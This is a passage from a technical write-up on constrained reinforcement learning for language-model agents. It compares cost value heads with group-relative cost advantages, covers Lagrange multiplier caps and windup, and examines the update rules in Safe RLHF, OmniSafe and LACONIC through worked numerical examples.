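The target is also vulnerable to errors in predicted costs. In the practical version, F(x) estimates the discounted number of future violations, which is never negative, so the target for λ(x) can fall below the current λ(x) only if the prediction is mistakenly negative. A predictor that outputs a small positive cost in a safe state would raise the multiplier there at every update. The method takes the higher of two cost predictions to avoid underestimating risk, which makes such errors more likely. For a language-model agent with a noisy judge, subtracting a tolerance from F(x) would let the multiplier come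 down again.

*Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization* (ICML 2026) instead corrects the policy update for a multiplier that lags behind the current violation. The effective multiplier serves the same purpose more simply. Any such correction that uses the latest measured cost would also carry that batch's sampling error into the policy update.

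## Estimating cost with a value head or without a critic

The λ update uses only the average cost of complete episodes. The policy update also has to assign that cost to particular actions. A cost value head, which predicts the remaining cost, or a comparison of several episodes on the same prompt can help with this. Neither makes λ less noisy by itself, because λ still depends on the same few dozen episode costs.

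### What each update needs

If 3 of 64 episodes contain a violation, the λ update uses only the 4.7% violation rate. λ would move by the same amount even if a perfect value head identified the call that led to each violation. Stooke and colleagues therefore train a cost critic for the policy update but set λ from sampled episode costs. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026), a robot control paper, also updates λ only from the costs of completed episodes.

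The policy update and the λ update are sensitive to different errors. If a judge adds 0.03 to every episode's cost, comparisons between episodes do not change, but the rate used to update λ is three percentage points too high. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) addresses this problem in GRPO training of vision-language models by calibrating the cost scores with a few hundred labelled responses. It also stops GRPO's standardisation from cancelling λ. Harmful responses on held-out prompts fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%. The same model labelled the calibration and test responses, so the test could not detect that model's labelling errors.

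A trainer could reduce the noise in λ by using the head's predictions instead of measured costs, but the head's bias would then affect λ and shift the cost limit, as a judge's errors do.

Discounting adds another bias. ALGD, one of the methods that Simsir and colleagues tested, constrains a discounted cost critic. Its code converts an episode limit d into the threshold

d(1 − γ^H)/((1 − γ)H)

where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps. The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. For an agent with 50 tool calls, γ = 0.99 and an intended limit of 5%, the true limit would be about 6.5% if every violation came at the last call and just under 4% if every violation came at the first.

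Predictions can reduce the noise without adding bias if they only correct the measured average:

measured cost − average prediction for the batch's prompts + average prediction for a large pool of prompts

The head makes these predictions from the prompts alone, so the pool needs no new episodes. Its errors cancel on average if it has not yet trained on the batch. In the earlier example with eight prompts and eight episodes on each, perfect predictions of each prompt's violation rate would reduce the standard error from 4.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

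A value head might also shorten the delay by scoring unfinished episodes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a critic for mathematical reasoning scored truncated answers about as accurately as complete ones. But training with the critic's continuous score as the reward outperformed ordinary PPO only at first, and the advantage later disappeared. A cost head used to update λ would therefore need regular checks against complete episodes.

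### Cost value heads

Let c_t be the cost of step t, where a step can be a token or a whole tool call. The head's output V_C(s_t) is the predicted cost from that step to the end of the episode. The simplest training target is the observed cost over those steps. A bootstrapped target, c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}), replaces the observed cost after step t with the head's prediction at the next step. This target is less noisy, but it passes errors in later predictions back to earlier steps.

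Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two approaches when it computes the cost advantage for the policy update:

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γκδ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The mixing parameter κ is usually written λ, but here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At κ = 0, the advantage depends on the next prediction. At κ = 1, it is the discounted cost that followed, minus the prediction.

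Suppose the head predicts a remaining cost of 0.05 before a coding agent writes a cleanup script and 0.40 afterwards. The agent then runs the script, which deletes files outside the project for a cost of 1, and the episode ends. With γ = 1, the two differences are 0.35 and 0.60. Writing the script therefore has a cost advantage of 0.35 at κ = 0, 0.92 at κ = 0.95 and 0.95 at κ = 1. An earlier call that left the predicted cost at 0.05 would have a cost advantage of 0 at κ = 0 and 0.95 at κ = 1.

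The values of γ and κ matter more when each step is a token. Girgis and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95 per token in their PPO baseline. If 500 tokens separated the script from its execution, discounting would leave only 0.7% of the cost. Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting, but with κ = 0.95 the observed cost would still have almost no direct weight 500 tokens earlier, so the advantage there would depend almost entirely on the head's predictions.

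#### Separate heads for reward and cost

A single critic could predict the combined value, reward minus λ times cost, as in Tessler and colleagues' method, but Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the expected remaining cost is 0.4, the combined value should immediately fall by 0.12. With separate heads it does, because the trainer applies the new λ to the predicted cost. A single critic has to learn the change from new data, and until it does, its error adds noise to the policy update, and also bias if κ is below 1.

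Girgis and colleagues attach a separate linear head for each signal to a shared value network, so adding a cost head takes little extra memory if the trainer already has a reward critic. They train the value network for 200 steps before updating the policy.

### How cost critics fail

#### Underestimated costs

When λ is positive, the policy favours actions with low predicted costs, including actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose four actions all have a true cost of 0.10, and the critic's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the four predictions will average about 0.05.

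*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that underestimates of cost can grow because they become part of the training target for earlier actions. It found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. It proposes replacing the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) instead adds a cost near remembered unsafe states.

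Better control of λ does not correct a critic that underestimates cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that PID-Lagrangian methods trained on stored experience also have this problem. Even if λ rises in response to true episode costs, it multiplies a predicted cost that is too low.

Simsir and colleagues report an extreme case in their SAC-Lagrangian baseline, where the cost critic's predictions reached about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100, and the run's return collapsed. The policy was minimising λ times the predicted cost, and nothing stopped the prediction from going below zero. They fixed this by flooring the critic's predictions at zero. The floor stops impossible negative predictions from rewarding the policy, but the critic can still predict zero when the true cost is 10.

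The paper's main method avoids the problem by using a predictor whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The predictor estimates the chance that a cost will occur, giving more weight to costs that would occur sooner. In a car-navigation task, replacing it with an ordinary discounted cost critic lowered return and increased violations. On a simulated running robot, the bounded predictor gave the lowest cost but a lower peak return. A coding agent could use a similar head to predict whether the rest of an episode will contain a violation.

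PPO is less prone to this failure because it uses the costs of sampled actions and does not search directly for the lowest predicted cost. It becomes more prone as κ falls, because the advantages then rely more on the critic.

#### Sparse costs in long episodes

*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* tests a cost that appears only at the end of a 3,605-step episode, when a hybrid vehicle's battery charge must be within a narrow band. Over the last fifth of training, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the constraint in 27.4% of episodes, compared with 75.4% for the paper's critic-free method. The paper attributes the baseline's poor result to prediction errors that build up over the long episode.

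The critic-free method also ranks episodes by how well they meet the constraint, so the critic is not the only difference between the two methods. A single run with one of the ranking weights cut to a tenth still reached 51.1%. This suggests that removing the critic helped, although the methods also differed in tuning.

The paper's reward formula multiplies λ by each episode's violation, so worse episodes get larger penalties. This contradicts the paper's further claim that a Lagrangian penalty cannot distinguish large violations from small ones because λ depends on the batch average.

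When violations are rare, a poor cost head can look accurate. At a 5% violation rate, a head that always predicts 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.0475, even though it gives dangerous and harmless commands the same score. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, would be zero, which would reveal the problem. Explained variance is less useful for comparing critics from different runs. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found higher explained variance with its method than with PPO, but cautions that the measure also depends on each policy's episodes and how much their returns vary.

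### Value models in language-model training

Recent comparisons of training with and without a critic mostly concern reward, so they are indirect evidence about cost. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that PPO generally performed best at small batch sizes. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed PPO versions that relied heavily on the critic's predictions and matched versions that relied on them lightly. The batch size at which GRPO caught up grew with episode length and task complexity.

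Critics were worthwhile at small compute budgets, even after counting the compute used to train them. At large budgets, GRPO matched PPO with less compute. A reward critic may therefore help when training a coding agent with 40-minute episodes and 32 episodes per batch. But the paper used only one starting model in each language-model setting, and its two settings differed in more than episode length.

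*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) found that GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed abruptly in long tasks. PPO was steadier but learned more slowly, because its critic needed substantial warm-up. On question answering, PPO and GRPO had similar final scores, with 34.6 and 34.7 in one set of results and 40.5 and 39.5 in the other.

When violations are rare, the case for a critic is weaker than these results suggest. The group comparison is noisy because a small batch contains few violations, but the critic also has few violations to learn from.

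### Group-relative cost advantages

In a group of G episodes on the same prompt, with mean cost C̄, the cost advantage of episode i is

A_i^C = C_i − C̄

If cost is 0 or 1 and one episode in a group of eight contains a violation, that episode's cost advantage is 7/8 and each other episode's is −1/8. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how strongly the policy responds to λ.

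If every episode in the group has the same cost, all the cost advantages are zero. At a violation rate of 5%, the chance that a group of eight contains no violation is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the general probability of a group with identical binary outcomes:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At p = 2% and G = 8, the probability that all outcomes in a group are identical is about 85%. Identical outcomes are common even when the outcome being measured is not rare. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with identical rewards in 58.8% of training steps, and the share rose during training.

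With 64 episodes in eight groups and a 5% violation rate, on average only 2.7 groups provide a cost gradient, though the λ update still uses all 64 costs. Groups without violations add noise but little bias. Without division by the standard deviation, the average cost gradient is (G − 1)/G of its true value, or 87.5% for groups of eight.

#### Windup when violations are rare

As violations become rarer, the policy responds more slowly, but λ does not. Suppose the policy's only choice is whether to take a risky shortcut, which it does with probability p. With a plain gradient step on the log-odds of taking the shortcut, p changes at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]². At the same λ, the violation rate therefore falls about one-eleventh as fast at 5% as at 20%.

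If the limit is 2%, the violation rate stays near 5% and the dual step is 1, λ rises by 0.03 per update and reaches 0.9 after 30 updates. It can then fall by at most 0.02 per update, because the measured rate cannot be below zero, so returning to zero takes at least 45 updates. During that time most groups contain no violations, so the policy learns from reward alone on those prompts. When a violation appears, its penalty uses the λ that accumulated earlier.

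Windup is worse if some tasks always lead to violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on every attempt at 5% of tasks and never on the others. All attempts within a group then have the same cost, so the cost gradient is zero whatever the value of λ. With a 2% limit, λ rises by 0.03 per update without end. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a group of uniformly unsafe responses likewise gives no reward gradient.

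An accurate value head would not solve this problem, because it would learn to predict a violation on those tasks and the cost advantage would again be zero. The agent first has to try something different, which might require more random sampling or demonstrations of a safe solution.

Some trainers save computation by discarding groups of attempts whose rewards are identical. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these "zero-variance prompts". In constrained training, this can discard useful cost data. If all eight attempts pass the tests but one deletes files outside the project, the rewards are identical but the costs are not. The trainer should discard a group only if both are identical, and it should calculate the average cost used to update λ before discarding any groups.

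#### Larger groups

Larger groups are more likely to contain both outcomes, but a fixed number of episodes then covers fewer prompts. The table assumes 64 episodes per update and an average violation rate of 5%. In the "unequal risk" column and the last column, the rates differ between prompts enough to give violations within a group a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier section on noise.

| Group size | Groups without violations, equal risk | Groups without violations, unequal risk | Standard error of measured rate |
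|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 79% | 4.2 points |
| 16 | 44% | 71% | 5.4 points |
| 32 | 19% | 63% | 7.3 points |
| 64 | 4% | 55% | 10.0 points |

If some tasks are much riskier than others, larger groups recover little of the missing cost gradient and make λ much noisier. The batch contains only 3.2 violating episodes on average at every group size. Larger groups are more useful when the trainer can run extra episodes without reducing the number of prompts.

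#### Credit for individual steps

A group-relative cost advantage applies to the whole episode, so if one of 50 tool calls is unsafe, the update discourages the other 49 as well. When the cost measure identifies the unsafe call, the trainer can exclude later calls from the penalty, since they could not have caused the violation. If the violation occurs at call 20, this removes the penalty from the last 30 calls.

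*GAGPO* (2026) calculates step-level advantages with a GAE-style estimate from grouped episodes, without a critic. Such comparisons may be hard for a coding agent, because two attempts at the same task can soon have quite different transcripts. Another option is to run extra episodes from an intermediate point and compare their costs, but when violations are as rare as 5%, one or two continuations provide little information about risk.

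Step-level credit makes better use of the violations in a batch. It does not create a cost gradient in a group where every call is safe, and it does not change the average cost used to update λ.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues compare two ways to combine reward and cost in GRPO. The first, which they call scalarised rewards, calculates reward minus weighted cost for each episode and then standardises this total within the group. The second, scalarised advantages, standardises reward and cost separately before combining them. The difference matters because the standard deviation of the total depends on λ. Under the first method, the weight on the standardised cost is

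λσ_C/σ_S

where σ_C is the standard deviation of cost in the group and σ_S is that of the total.

Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests and one contains a violation. Only cost then makes the total vary, so σ_S = λσ_C and the weight is 1 for any positive λ. The violating episode has an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 5. If only four attempts pass, the weight at λ = 0.01 is about 0.007. The same multiplier can therefore have a strong effect on one prompt and almost none on another. With separate standardisation, the penalty is proportional to λ in both groups.

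Separate standardisation also changes how the policy responds to λ, but more predictably. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the length of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its binary outcomes. It follows that, for groups of eight, standardisation multiplies the average cost gradient by about 2.5 at a 5% violation rate and the reward gradient by about 1.9 at a 50% success rate. Cost then has about a third more weight relative to reward than λ gives it in the Lagrangian. A developer should measure the policy's response to λ with standardisation in place.

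#### The experiments

The first test was a 10 × 10 gridworld in which an agent had to reach a goal while rarely stepping on lava or running its battery low. Both violation rates were limited to 1%, and each update used eight groups of eight episodes. With scalarised rewards, both rates fell close to zero early in training even though the multipliers stayed small. With scalarised advantages, the rates rose towards their limits, and training varied less across five seeds.

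In runs with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava visits under scalarised rewards. The cancellation in the coding example would explain this, because any positive penalty has full strength when every attempt in a group earns the same reward.

Of the other two tests, one trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, and the other trained language models of three sizes to solve school mathematics problems. The multipliers were computed with a softmax, which makes the weights on reward and costs sum to 1. In the driving test, the limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction allowed violations in 1% of cases. In the mathematics test, the objective was short answers, with constraints on correctness and format.

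| Test | PPO with multipliers | GRPO, scalarised rewards | GRPO, scalarised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

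Scalarised advantages beat scalarised rewards in every row. The comparison with PPO, which used value heads, is less clear. PPO scored higher on the synthetic driving scenes and avoided at-fault collisions more often in both sets, with 98.6% compliance on the real scenes against 95.7%. The driving and mathematics results also have no reported spread across training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

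Scalarised rewards enforced the constraint too strongly in the gridworld but too weakly in driving. The multiplier for staying in the drivable area nearly reached its maximum, but compliance stayed below target while route progress kept improving. Girgis and colleagues argue that scalarised rewards favour the terms that vary most within a group. Even with scalarised advantages, the driving model stayed in the drivable area in only 92.8% of the real test scenes, against a target of 99%.

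*GPAgentBench-2K* also standardises each part separately for its simulated clinicians and treats safety and diagnostic cost as separate cost terms. It reports the resulting safety levels directly because the method does not guarantee that the agent meets the limit.

### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* applies Constrained GRPO's separate standardisation to a robot arm that must complete tasks without hitting obstacles. It runs groups of 16 imagined episodes in its world model. A safety head predicts the chance of contact at each step, and an episode's cost is the average of its 16 highest predictions. The same predicted costs set λ, with a limit of 0.2 and a dual step of 0.05.

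This safety head covers only the next few movements, so it is not a cost value head, which would predict the cost of the rest of the episode. On held-out data, it ranked steps with contact above steps without contact 91% to 97% of the time. Good ranking helps the policy update, but λ also depends on the level of the predictions, which a ranking test does not measure.

Continuous costs avoid groups with exactly zero gradient, but standardising them can exaggerate harmless differences. Two episodes with predicted costs of 0.01 and 0.02 have the same standardised costs as two with 0.1 and 0.9. The policy update would penalise the episode with the higher predicted cost equally in both pairs, even if the first difference were only prediction error. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid this.

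On the training layouts, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the strongest baseline. On new layouts, with obstacles farther from the target, the two were almost equal at 49.62% and 49.50%.

In a test on one task, adapting λ raised collision-free success from 46% to 48% but reduced overall task success from 68% to 60%. The initial value of λ mattered much more. Collision-free success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and with these settings λ can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a run that started at 0.6 would still have λ at 0.4 or higher after 20 updates.

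At the selected checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, so λ was still falling. The SafeDojo paper also cautions that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not prove that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

### Comparing the two approaches

Memory is the clearest difference. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that PPO's critic is often as large as the policy. *FOCUS* (2026), which trains agents for up to 80 turns, used a 9-billion-parameter critic for an agent of the same size and a 4-billion-parameter critic for a 27-billion-parameter agent. In both cases the critic had its own GPU. GRPO needed neither a critic nor the additional GPU.

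| | Cost value head | Group-relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Lower if predictions are accurate; can separate risky calls from harmless ones | Higher, because all calls in an episode share one advantage; noise in the baseline falls with the square root of group size |
| Bias | Prediction errors enter the policy update when κ is below 1 | Small without division by the standard deviation; division changes the response to λ |
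| Memory | Often a second large network, though reward and cost heads can share it | No critic |
| Rare costs | Few violations to learn from; may predict the average rate everywhere | No cost gradient from groups without violations |

A coding agent that trains on 32 episodes in each of 80 iterations, with a 5% violation rate, produces only 128 violating episodes. That is little data for teaching a value head to locate risk within 50 tool calls, so group-relative costs are a reasonable default here, especially if the cost measure can identify the unsafe call. A value head becomes more attractive if the trainer already has a reward critic or can train the cost head on many recorded episodes first. Setting κ close to 1 would limit the harm from the head's mistakes while it is still learning.

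## Multiplier limits and other settings in training code

Training code often puts a cap on λ. With a cap Λ, the dual ascent rule becomes

λ ← min(Λ, max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d)))

The cap on λ limits the harm from a bad cost estimate. In the earlier example of a judge that flags 8% of clean episodes, λ rises by 0.03 per update even if the agent is perfectly safe, so it would reach 9 after 300 updates without a cap. If the cap is 1, λ stops rising after 34 updates, and the penalty for a flagged episode never exceeds the reward for one solved task.

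The cap also limits windup. At a 5% limit, λ can fall by at most 0.05 per update, so returning to zero takes at least 180 updates from λ = 9 but could take as few as 20 from λ = 1.

In the toy loop, where the limit is 2 and the right λ is 1, a cap of 1.5 on λ reduces the first overshoot, so the lowest cost is 1.81 instead of 1.30. But cost takes 13 steps to get below the limit instead of 8. A cap of 0.6 is too low, because cost settles at 2.4, the policy's best response to that λ, and more training does not bring it down.

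### An upper bound on the right multiplier

A developer who already has a safe policy can calculate a cap that is high enough. Suppose the safe policy's cost is below the limit by σ, its slack. The first section showed that V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d), where V is the best reward under a given limit and λ is the optimal multiplier at d. Setting d′ = d − σ gives

λ ≤ (V(d) − V(d − σ))/σ ≤ Δ/σ

where Δ is the highest reward any policy could earn minus the safe policy's reward. The second step holds because the safe policy's reward is at most V(d − σ).

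For example, a coding agent that never uses the shell might solve 30% of tasks and violate a rule in 1% of episodes. If no policy could solve more than 60%, and the violation limit is 5%, the optimal λ is at most 0.3/0.04 = 7.5. If the 1% comes from 400 episodes, its standard error is half a percentage point, and violation rates within two standard errors give bounds from 6 to 10. If the limit is no higher than the cost of the safest known policy, the formula gives no bound.

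Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same argument to bound the violation remaining when the cap Λ is too low. A policy that is optimal at λ = Λ scores at least as well as the safe policy at that λ, so its violation is at most Δ/Λ − σ. For the coding agent, a cap of 5 leaves at most 2 points of violation and a cap of 2 leaves at most 11. These are worst cases, and if the right λ is 0.5, a cap of 2 is more than high enough.

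The bound is in units of raw reward and cost, so the developer has to convert it if the training code standardises advantages before applying λ.

*LACONIC* caps the multiplier for a different reason, to stop a short wrong answer from scoring above a long correct one. Its cap is B/(L_max − B), where B is the limit on average response length in tokens and L_max is the longest response allowed. With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the cap is 1. If an agent's cost is 1 in any episode with a violation, a cap below 1 likewise means that solving a task with a violation always scores better than failing without one. A developer who would rather the agent fail than delete files needs a cap above 1.

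### When λ stays at its cap

A run stuck at its cap is effectively training with a fixed weight. Sometimes this is temporary, as it was early in the DiveR-CT red-teaming run. If λ stays there after cost has stopped falling, there are several possible causes:

| Cause | What the developer would find |
|---|---|
| Cap too low | Cost falls when a copy of the run continues with a higher cap |
| Infeasible limit | Cost stays above the limit even when a copy trains on cost alone |
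| Biased cost model | Labels on randomly chosen episodes put the true cost at or below the limit |
| Policy cannot respond | Nearly all groups have identical costs, or a drift penalty or clipping blocks the change |

Checking the judge's labels before raising the multiplier cap takes little work and can show whether false positives are inflating the measured violation rate. With a judge that catches 90% of violations and flags 8% of clean episodes, an agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a measured rate of 8.8%. In 200 random episodes, the judge would flag about 18, but labellers would find about two violations. Raising the cap in this case would push the agent harder to avoid permitted actions that look risky.

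An infeasible limit and an unresponsive policy are harder to tell apart, because training on cost alone fails in both cases. The developer can test for this by telling the agent in its prompt not to use the shell. If its violation rate then falls below the limit, a feasible policy exists and training has failed to reach it. If even a heavily restricted agent exceeds the limit, the developer has to change the tasks, the tools or the limit.

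The share of updates in which λ is within 5% of its cap is easy to log. Yu and colleagues report it for five simulated robots, with λ capped at 10. The share was zero for four robots and 2.4% for the fifth, so the cap had little effect on these runs.

### Safe RLHF's cost model and update rule

Safe RLHF (2023) applied dual ascent to a 7-billion-parameter chat model that wrote single responses. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on judgements from human annotators, who labelled each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. One part of the loss trains the cost model to match the rankings, and the other pushes the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for safe ones.

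The multiplier depends on that zero point. Adding 3 to every cost leaves all rankings unchanged but raises every measured violation by 3. A model trained on rankings alone agreed with the safety labels 55.4% of the time. The cost models used in training agreed 95.6% of the time in the first of three rounds and about 85% in the others. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the later two, where the stricter limit left a margin against unsafe responses.

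The update acts on the logarithm of λ. With v for the average cost minus the limit, it is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλv

The extra λ on the right comes from differentiating λv with respect to ln λ. For small steps, the rule changes 1/λ by about −αv, so 1/λ acts as a running total of how far the policy has been under the limit. As a result, λ behaves very differently than it does in ordinary dual ascent.

If violations persist, λ grows faster and faster. With α = 0.1 and a constant violation of 1, it rises from 1 to 1.9 after five updates, 5.6 after nine and more than 300 after twelve. A cap therefore matters much more here than in ordinary dual ascent, but the paper's list of settings does not include one.

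After cost has stayed below the limit for a long time, λ responds slowly to a violation. Suppose λ starts at 1 and cost stays 2 below the limit for 100 updates, so that λ falls to about 0.05. If cost then jumps to 2 above the limit, λ needs about another 100 updates to return to 1. In ordinary dual ascent, λ would have stopped falling at zero and would be back at 1 after five updates. A lower bound on λ of, say, 0.2 would fix most of this problem.

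#### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive method when evaluators compared each model's answers with the starting model's.

This is useful evidence for adapting λ, but the cause of the difference is unclear. If λ settles, using its final value as a fixed weight should give the same optimal policy. The advantage could come from the order in which the model learned reward and safety, or from the lack of tested fixed weights between 2 and 5.

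Over all three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also collected new attack prompts and retrained the cost model between rounds, so only part of the drop is due to the multiplier.

### A sudden rise in cost

A run script by PKU-Alignment, the group behind Safe RLHF, starts λ at 1 and caps it at 5. Its step size for λ is 0.1, larger than the 0.01 and 0.04 in the Safe RLHF paper. The script starts updating λ immediately and averages cost over a window of 128 episodes, or eight batches on one device that handles 16 episodes per batch.

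Suppose average cost has been at the limit of 0, with λ = 1, and then jumps to 2 in every new batch. To isolate the multiplier, assume that the policy does not respond for ten updates. The paper's update rule then gives these values:

| Updates after the jump | Average in the window | λ without a cap | λ with the cap | λ under ordinary dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
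| 4 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 1.90 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 12.4 | 5.00 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 150 | 5.00 | 2.30 |

λ barely moves at first because seven of the eight batches in the window predate the jump. By the time the window has caught up, λ is rising so fast that only the cap stops it. With the paper's smaller steps of 0.01 and 0.04 and the same window, λ would be only 1.12 and 1.73 after nine updates.

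Now suppose the policy overcorrects after the tenth update, and new batches have an average cost of −2. The window still contains the old violations, so λ stays at 5 for four more updates and doesn't fall below 1 until the ninth. During that time, the penalty remains heavy even though the policy no longer violates the constraint. A shorter window or a smaller step would help.

Updating λ without an initial delay is also risky because the first update uses a single batch, whose average has about 2.8 times the standard error of a full-window average. Holding λ at its initial value for the first eight updates would let the window fill.

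### Rescaling the policy update

Dai and colleagues, like Stooke and colleagues, divide the policy's combined reward and cost loss by 1 + λ so that a sudden jump in λ cannot produce a huge policy step. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 5, the cost weight is 5/6.

The division does not damp the oscillation. In the toy loop, it halves the policy step near the solution, where λ = 1, so the policy responds more slowly. With a dual step of 0.5, 61% of a swing remains after each cycle, compared with 49% without the division.

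It also limits what a high λ can achieve. Safe RLHF includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model in both the reward and the cost. After the division, the policy maximises

(reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) − β × drift

As λ grows, the objective approaches −cost − β × drift. Raising λ from 5 to 50 increases the weight on cost by only 18%. If cost is still over the limit at λ = 5, raising the cap on λ may do little to lower it, and the developer may need to reduce β instead.

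The softmax multipliers that Girgis and colleagues used in their driving and mathematics tests are closely related. With one cost and a trainable number z, a softmax can weight reward by 1/(1 + eᶻ) and cost by eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), which is the same rescaling with λ = eᶻ.

With several costs, raising the multiplier for one reduces the weights of the others, as well as that of reward. Suppose two costs each need three times the weight of reward, so the weights are about 0.14 for reward and 0.43 for each cost. If the multiplier for one cost doubles, the weights become 0.1 for reward, 0.6 for that cost and 0.3 for the other. The other cost still has three times the weight of reward, but its share of the update has fallen by 30%.

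A softmax weight can also get stuck near its maximum of 1. If the code updates z by gradient descent through the softmax, the gradient contains a factor w(1 − w), where w is the weight on cost. This factor falls from 0.25 at w = 0.5 to about 0.01 at w = 0.99, so a weight that has risen too far comes down very slowly.

### Windup behind the cap

With PID control, capping λ is not enough, because the accumulated violation is a separate variable that can keep growing after λ reaches its cap.

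In OmniSafe's PID code, the setting `penalty_max` limits only the final λ, so the integral term can keep growing after λ reaches its cap. Suppose the cap is 1, the integral gain is 1, the other gains are zero and the limit on the violation rate is 5%. If the violation rate stays at 15% for 50 updates, the integral term reaches 5 while λ stays at 1. If the rate then drops to 2%, the integral term falls by 0.03 per update, so λ takes 134 updates to fall below its cap. That is longer than the training run of Rajput and Vogelstein's coding agent, which lasted 80 iterations.

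The simplest fix is to apply the cap to the integral term as well, so that λ begins to fall at the first compliant update. OmniSafe similarly limits both the integral term and λ to the range from 0 to 1 when its `diff_norm` option is on. Its `sum_norm` option disables `penalty_max` without adding another limit, so a developer who sets both `sum_norm` and `penalty_max` may wrongly believe that λ is capped.

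OmniSafe's ordinary dual ascent has no separate integral term, so a cap on λ would be enough to stop windup. But its documentation page *Lagrange Multiplier* lists the default upper bound as "None", so λ can grow indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit.

### Adam on the multiplier

OmniSafe's ordinary class also lets the developer choose an optimiser for λ. With Adam, the update is the step size times a running average of the violation, divided by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first update, both averages contain a single value, so the ratio is 1 or −1, which is why the size of the first violation made no difference to λ in Tetteh and Fleming's runs.

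Momentum causes a different problem, because it can keep λ rising after the violation rate falls below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, the first batch has a violation rate of 15%, and every later batch has a rate of 4%. Ordinary dual ascent would raise λ once and then start lowering it. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, λ rises for six more updates.

Adam can also cancel the benefit of larger batches. When cost is close to the limit, most of the measured violation is sampling noise. Quadrupling the batch halves that noise, but Adam divides by the typical size of recent violations, which also halves, so the steps in λ stay about the same size. If the policy did not respond to λ, a step size of 0.035 would make λ drift by about 0.35 over 100 updates at any batch size. An ordinary gradient step avoids all of these problems and needs no extra state.

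### Clipping the cost in the policy update

The cost in *LACONIC* is the fraction by which a response exceeds the token budget B. In the standard method, a response of L tokens has cost (L − B)/B, which is negative when the response is under budget. Whenever λ is positive, the policy therefore earns a bonus for shortening a response, even one already well within the budget.

With this cost and a budget of 550 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct fell from 40% to 8% during training, and its answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens. *LACONIC* replaces negative costs with zero in the policy update, which removes the bonus. It keeps them in the λ update, so λ still falls when the average length is below the budget. Replacing them there too would prevent λ from ever falling.

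GRPO's standardisation probably made the collapse worse. In groups where every answer is correct, it makes the pressure to shorten answers equally strong at any positive λ, just as it does with scalarised rewards. The clipped cost removes this pressure when all the answers fit the budget.

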